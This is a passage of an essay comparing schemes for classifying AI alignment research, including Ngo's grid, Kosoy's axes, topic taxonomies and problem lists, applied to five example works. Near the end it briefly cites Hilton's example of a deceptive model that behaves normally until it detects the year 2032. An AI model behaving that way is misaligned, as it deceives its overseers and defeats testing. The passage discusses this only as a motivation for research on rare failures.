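- *Scientist AI* is Bengio's proposal for a predictor with no goals of its own.
- *Classical decision theory* asks how an idealised agent should choose, for example in Newcomb's problem.

These make ten pairs. A scheme merges a pair if it puts both works in the same category. Separating more pairs isn't automatically better, since a scheme with enough categories can separate any pair. What a reader can learn from a work's category also matters.

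### The plain grid

A simple grid can classify alignment research, with columns for assumptions about AI architecture and rows for methods. Bensinger's 2021 version had two columns, for prosaic and novel AI. This one adds a third for work that doesn't depend on the AI's design, and divides the methods into experiment, proof and conceptual argument.

RLHF, rare-output estimation and preference tests are all classified as experiments on current techniques. Rare-output estimation is the least obvious of the three because deriving its estimators takes some mathematics, but Wu and Hilton found out which ones work by running them on transformers. Scientist AI is classified as work on new designs, supported by a proof and a lot of argument. Decision theory is design-neutral and supported mostly by argument.

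So this grid merges three pairs. Readers can see from it what kind of AI a piece of work is about and what sort of evidence to expect, but not what the work is for, so training a chatbot to be helpful looks the same as estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure.

### Ngo's grid

Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) sorts research by two features of the work itself, rather than into "alignment" and "capabilities" as people often do. It does so because researchers disagree about which effects are good, and because the same project can advance both alignment and capabilities. RLHF, for example, makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks.

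One dimension of Ngo's classification is whether research aims to improve average performance or to prevent the worst behaviour, which may be very rare. Ngo compares preventing the worst behaviour to computer security, which takes different skills from ordinary programming and is usually neglected unless it is some team's main job. "Pessimistic" falls between average and worst.

Ngo also sorts research by whether researchers are trying to make something work or to understand it. He splits the second group into behaviourists and cognitivists, terms he takes from psychology. Behaviourists there studied only what people and animals did, while cognitivists also studied what went on in their minds. He thinks machine learning today is roughly where psychology was in the 1950s, with most researchers studying how training data affects behaviour.

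| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo classes research near the bottom right as alignment and research near the top left as capabilities, and thinks most machine learning research is neither. He says the exact placements are subjective. For example, he puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row, despite a lot of rigorous science on the subject, because the best defences still seem fairly hacky.

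The grid directly covers two of the five works, if decision theory counts as part of agent foundations. Arb Research's 2025 tags, which use the same grid, cover the other three. Arb tags rare-output estimation, as part of heuristic explanations, "cognitive" and "worst-case". It tags both preference tests and Scientist AI "cognitive" and "pessimistic".

Ngo's grid therefore groups rare-output estimation with decision theory, although Wu and Hilton had to run each model billions of times to check their answers and decision theory may not require a computer at all. (Arb Research also tags heuristic explanations "maths/philosophy", but that isn't one of Ngo's rows.) The grid also groups preference tests, which are experiments on existing models, with Scientist AI, which nobody has tested. A surveyor could reasonably separate these two by calling the preference tests behaviourist, since they infer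 a model's utilities from its answers.

The columns are no easier to apply. Ngo puts RLHF and mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of what a network computes, in the pessimistic column. Arb Research moves the closest matching agendas to "average" and "worst-case". One likely reason is that Ngo's column is about which failures the research targets, while *Methodology* describes it as the agenda's "implied optimism". Someone who is optimistic about alignment in general can still work on failures that happen once in a billion runs.

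### Kosoy's axes

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads work on the learning-theoretic agenda, replied to *Defining alignment research* with changes to both of Ngo's axes and two additions.

Kosoy would replace "cognitivist or behaviourist" with a distinction between research that explains a mechanism and research that stays on the surface. Research can look inside a system and still stay on the surface, as when a researcher finds that adjusting some internal setting improves performance but can't explain why.

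Kosoy suggests "robust or fragile" in place of "worst-case or average-case". A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but they need a robust method if they can't tolerate even one failure. Kosoy prefers these terms partly because it's unclear what "average-case" averages over, and partly because a rare failure may have a systematic cause and not just be bad luck.

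A third axis is "one body or two". Alignment involves a person as well as an AI, and people are often confused about what they want. Kosoy wants one theory of agents that covers both the person and the AI, though other approaches could treat the two differently.

The last axis is "precise or vague". Scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance improves with size, are precise without explaining a mechanism. In Kosoy's view, some of Christiano's work aims to be robust but isn't very precise. Kosoy wasn't sure that precision needed its own axis, because robustness seems to require it.

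Kosoy didn't place the five works, so the following placements are a judgement.

| | Mechanism or surface | Robust or fragile | Bodies | Precise or vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Surface | Fragile | One | Vague |
| Rare-output estimation | Mechanism | Robust | One | Precise |
| Preference tests | Surface | Fragile | One | Precise |
| Scientist AI | Mechanism | Robust | One | Precise |
| Decision theory | Mechanism | Robust | Two | Precise |

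Some of these classifications are borderline. RLHF has an exact training rule but no exact claim about what the trained model will do. Preference tests are measurements, not safeguards, so "fragile" fits them awkwardly. Decision theory counts as two-body because the same theory is supposed to apply to people and machines.

The axes merge only one pair: rare-output estimation, which is about networks that developers already know how to train, and Scientist AI, which is about a predictor that nobody has built. Kosoy raises the question of what kind of AI to expect, but as a "relatively minor quibble". Ngo puts a lot of weight on understanding deep learning, while Kosoy thinks that deep learning may not be the right path and that it may be better to look for a kind of AI whose design is based on a better understanding from the start.

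Kosoy's remark could become a fifth axis, "deep learning or something else", but that axis might still not separate this pair, since Scientist AI would keep neural networks. The plain grid separates the two only because a new training objective counts as a new design, so a surveyor who uses the label "new design" should also record which part is new.

### Sorting by research area or by problem

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, sorts research by area. It has eight main headings, such as "Alignment", "Security" and "Robustness & Reliability", with 31 topics under them. It does not separate theoretical from empirical work because many of the topics contain both.

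That is a good reason not to split the topics. Scalable oversight, for example, includes debate, and research on debate includes both the prover-estimator theorem and the experiment with handwritten digits. But a survey can still label the theorem and the experiment separately.

The taxonomy lists RLHF under "Alignment" and decision theory under "Formal Methods & Structured Reasoning", a heading that partly names a method. Scientist AI probably belongs in the same category as decision theory, because that category covers the formal modelling of uncertainty. Preference tests fit best under "Interpretability & Transparency", which covers inferring what a model represents from its responses.

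Rare-output estimation is hard to place. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) stressed that rare failures can become much more common when a system receives new kinds of input, which suggests "Robustness & Reliability". But Hilton also argued for looking inside the model, and a surveyor who went by that would put the work under "Interpretability & Transparency", along with preference tests. The 31 topics separate all five works, but they still don't show what anyone assumes about future AI.

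Another option is to sort research by the problem it might solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts how many agendas address each of 13 problems, taken from a 2023 list by davidad. The problem with the most agendas, 29, is that goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations. The difficulty of specifying human values has 24. No agenda addresses the problem that a plan good enough to solve alignment might be too complex for people to check, a gap that a grid of assumptions and methods could not show.

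An agenda can address several problems, so agendas often share some problems but not all. Arb Research lists heuristic explanations, Scientist AI and agent foundations under the problem about goals in new situations, and lists each under other problems as well. It lists preference tests only under the problem of specifying values. RLHF fits naturally there too, since developers use it because they can't write down everything people want. A scheme that sorts agendas by problem therefore puts RLHF in the same group as preference tests.

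A scheme with very broad categories can fail to separate the works it classifies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. These categories help a company plan its defences, but all five works would fall under misalignment. Only RLHF also fits well under a second category, misuse, because developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

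The table compares the other five schemes. "Overlap" means two works share at least one problem but not all of them. The research areas are the taxonomy's eight main headings.

| Pair | Plain grid | Ngo | Kosoy | Research area | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, rare-output estimation | Merged | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| RLHF, preference tests | Merged | Separate | Separate | Separate | Merged |
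| RLHF, Scientist AI | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| RLHF, decision theory | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Overlap |
| Rare-output estimation, preference tests | Merged | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Rare-output estimation, Scientist AI | Separate | Separate | Merged | Separate | Overlap |
| Rare-output estimation, decision theory | Separate | Merged | Separate | Separate | Overlap |
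| Preference tests, Scientist AI | Separate | Merged | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Preference tests, decision theory | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Overlap |
| Scientist AI, decision theory | Separate | Separate | Separate | Merged | Overlap |

The plain grid has the most exact mergers, with three. Ngo's grid has two, but no pair of works is merged in both grids. With only five works, this could be partly luck. Still, it makes sense because the grids classify works by different things, and a survey could use both. Ngo's grid classifies them by what researchers are trying to understand or prevent, and the plain grid by what AI researchers expect and how they know what they claim to know.

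### Objections to the plain grid

The column for design-neutral work only needs to record the stated scope of a piece of work. A surveyor can write "neutral" for Altair's *Agent foundations* without agreeing that agency is the same whatever the agent is made of. Some theorists who ignore how AI is built may be relying on assumptions they haven't noticed, and a critic who wants to challenge their claims of neutrality can use the column to find those claims.

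A more serious difficulty is that many papers don't state an assumption. A paper on RLHF might show that a new way of collecting ratings makes a chatbot more helpful. That result holds whether or not language models ever lead to AGI, and its authors may disagree about whether they will. The plain grid put RLHF under current techniques only because researchers use it on current systems. The same kind of guess led surveyors to attribute beliefs to people who had never expressed them. It is better to record the assumption as "unstated" and list the system studied in a separate field. "Unstated" should also be separate from "neutral", since a paper that claims to cover every agent claims much more than one that doesn't mention the subject.

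An agenda can also use several methods. ARC tested rare-output estimators on small transformers and later proved a theorem about wide random networks, so no single method label would fit its agenda. Labelling each paper instead mostly solves this problem, and a paper that mixes methods can have more than one label. The totals then no longer add up to the number of papers, so anyone surveying the field would have to report, for instance, how many papers contain a proof rather than what share of the field is "mathematical".

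Extra labels also take time. Arb Research spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas, or about 140 hours in total. If labelling each of its 800 or so links took five minutes, that would add about 67 hours, nearly half as much again. Language models could suggest labels, but someone would have to check them, since the reviewers found that their own automatic sorting systematically left things out.

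Surveyors can easily mislabel a researcher's aims, because they have to guess them, but they can usually find the method and the system studied in the paper. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, for example, a researcher working on collective intelligence explained that the work was aimed at two particular problems on davidad's list, and at every level of alignment difficulty, not just the optimistic one.

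Readers might also help surveyors. A reader of *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* turned it into a spreadsheet and added nine columns for others to help fill in. One column is for how each topic is supposed to reduce risk, with the answers graded "Plausible", "Hope" and "Grand Hope". None of the nine covers what kind of AI the research assumes or how it reaches its conclusions.

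### A minimal record

Three fields per paper would be enough to keep the questions apart:

- *Assumption:* current techniques, new design, neutral or unstated. For a new design, the surveyor adds what is new.
- *Methods:* experiment, proof, conceptual argument, or any combination of these.
- *System studied:* whatever the researchers actually examined, or "none".

RLHF and decision theory are whole bodies of research, so their rows describe a typical paper.

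| Work | Assumption | Methods | System studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Unstated | Experiment | Existing language models |
| Rare-output estimation | Current techniques | Experiment, conceptual argument | Transformers with one, two and four layers |
| Preference tests | Current techniques | Experiment | 23 language models |
| Scientist AI | New design: new data format and training objective, same kind of network | Proof, conceptual argument | None |
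| Classical decision theory | Neutral | Conceptual argument, proof | None |

Rare-output estimation is classified under a second research method because its experiments alone don't justify the research. Importance sampling performed best in the tests, and the case for continuing to work on the other estimation methods is an argument about failures that nobody can find by searching. Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

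For preference tests, the entry "current techniques" fits better than "neutral", because Mazeika and colleagues drew their conclusions about language models and how those models' values change as they grow. "Neutral" is possible because expected utility theory is supposed to apply to any agent. A paper that used the same tests to argue that all capable agents become coherent would get the entry "neutral". Its last column would still list the same 23 models, so readers could see how far the claim goes beyond the sample.

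If LawZero trains its predictor and publishes the results, the paper reporting them will get its own row. The assumption will be the same as in the Scientist AI row above, but the methods will include experiment and the last column will list a system.
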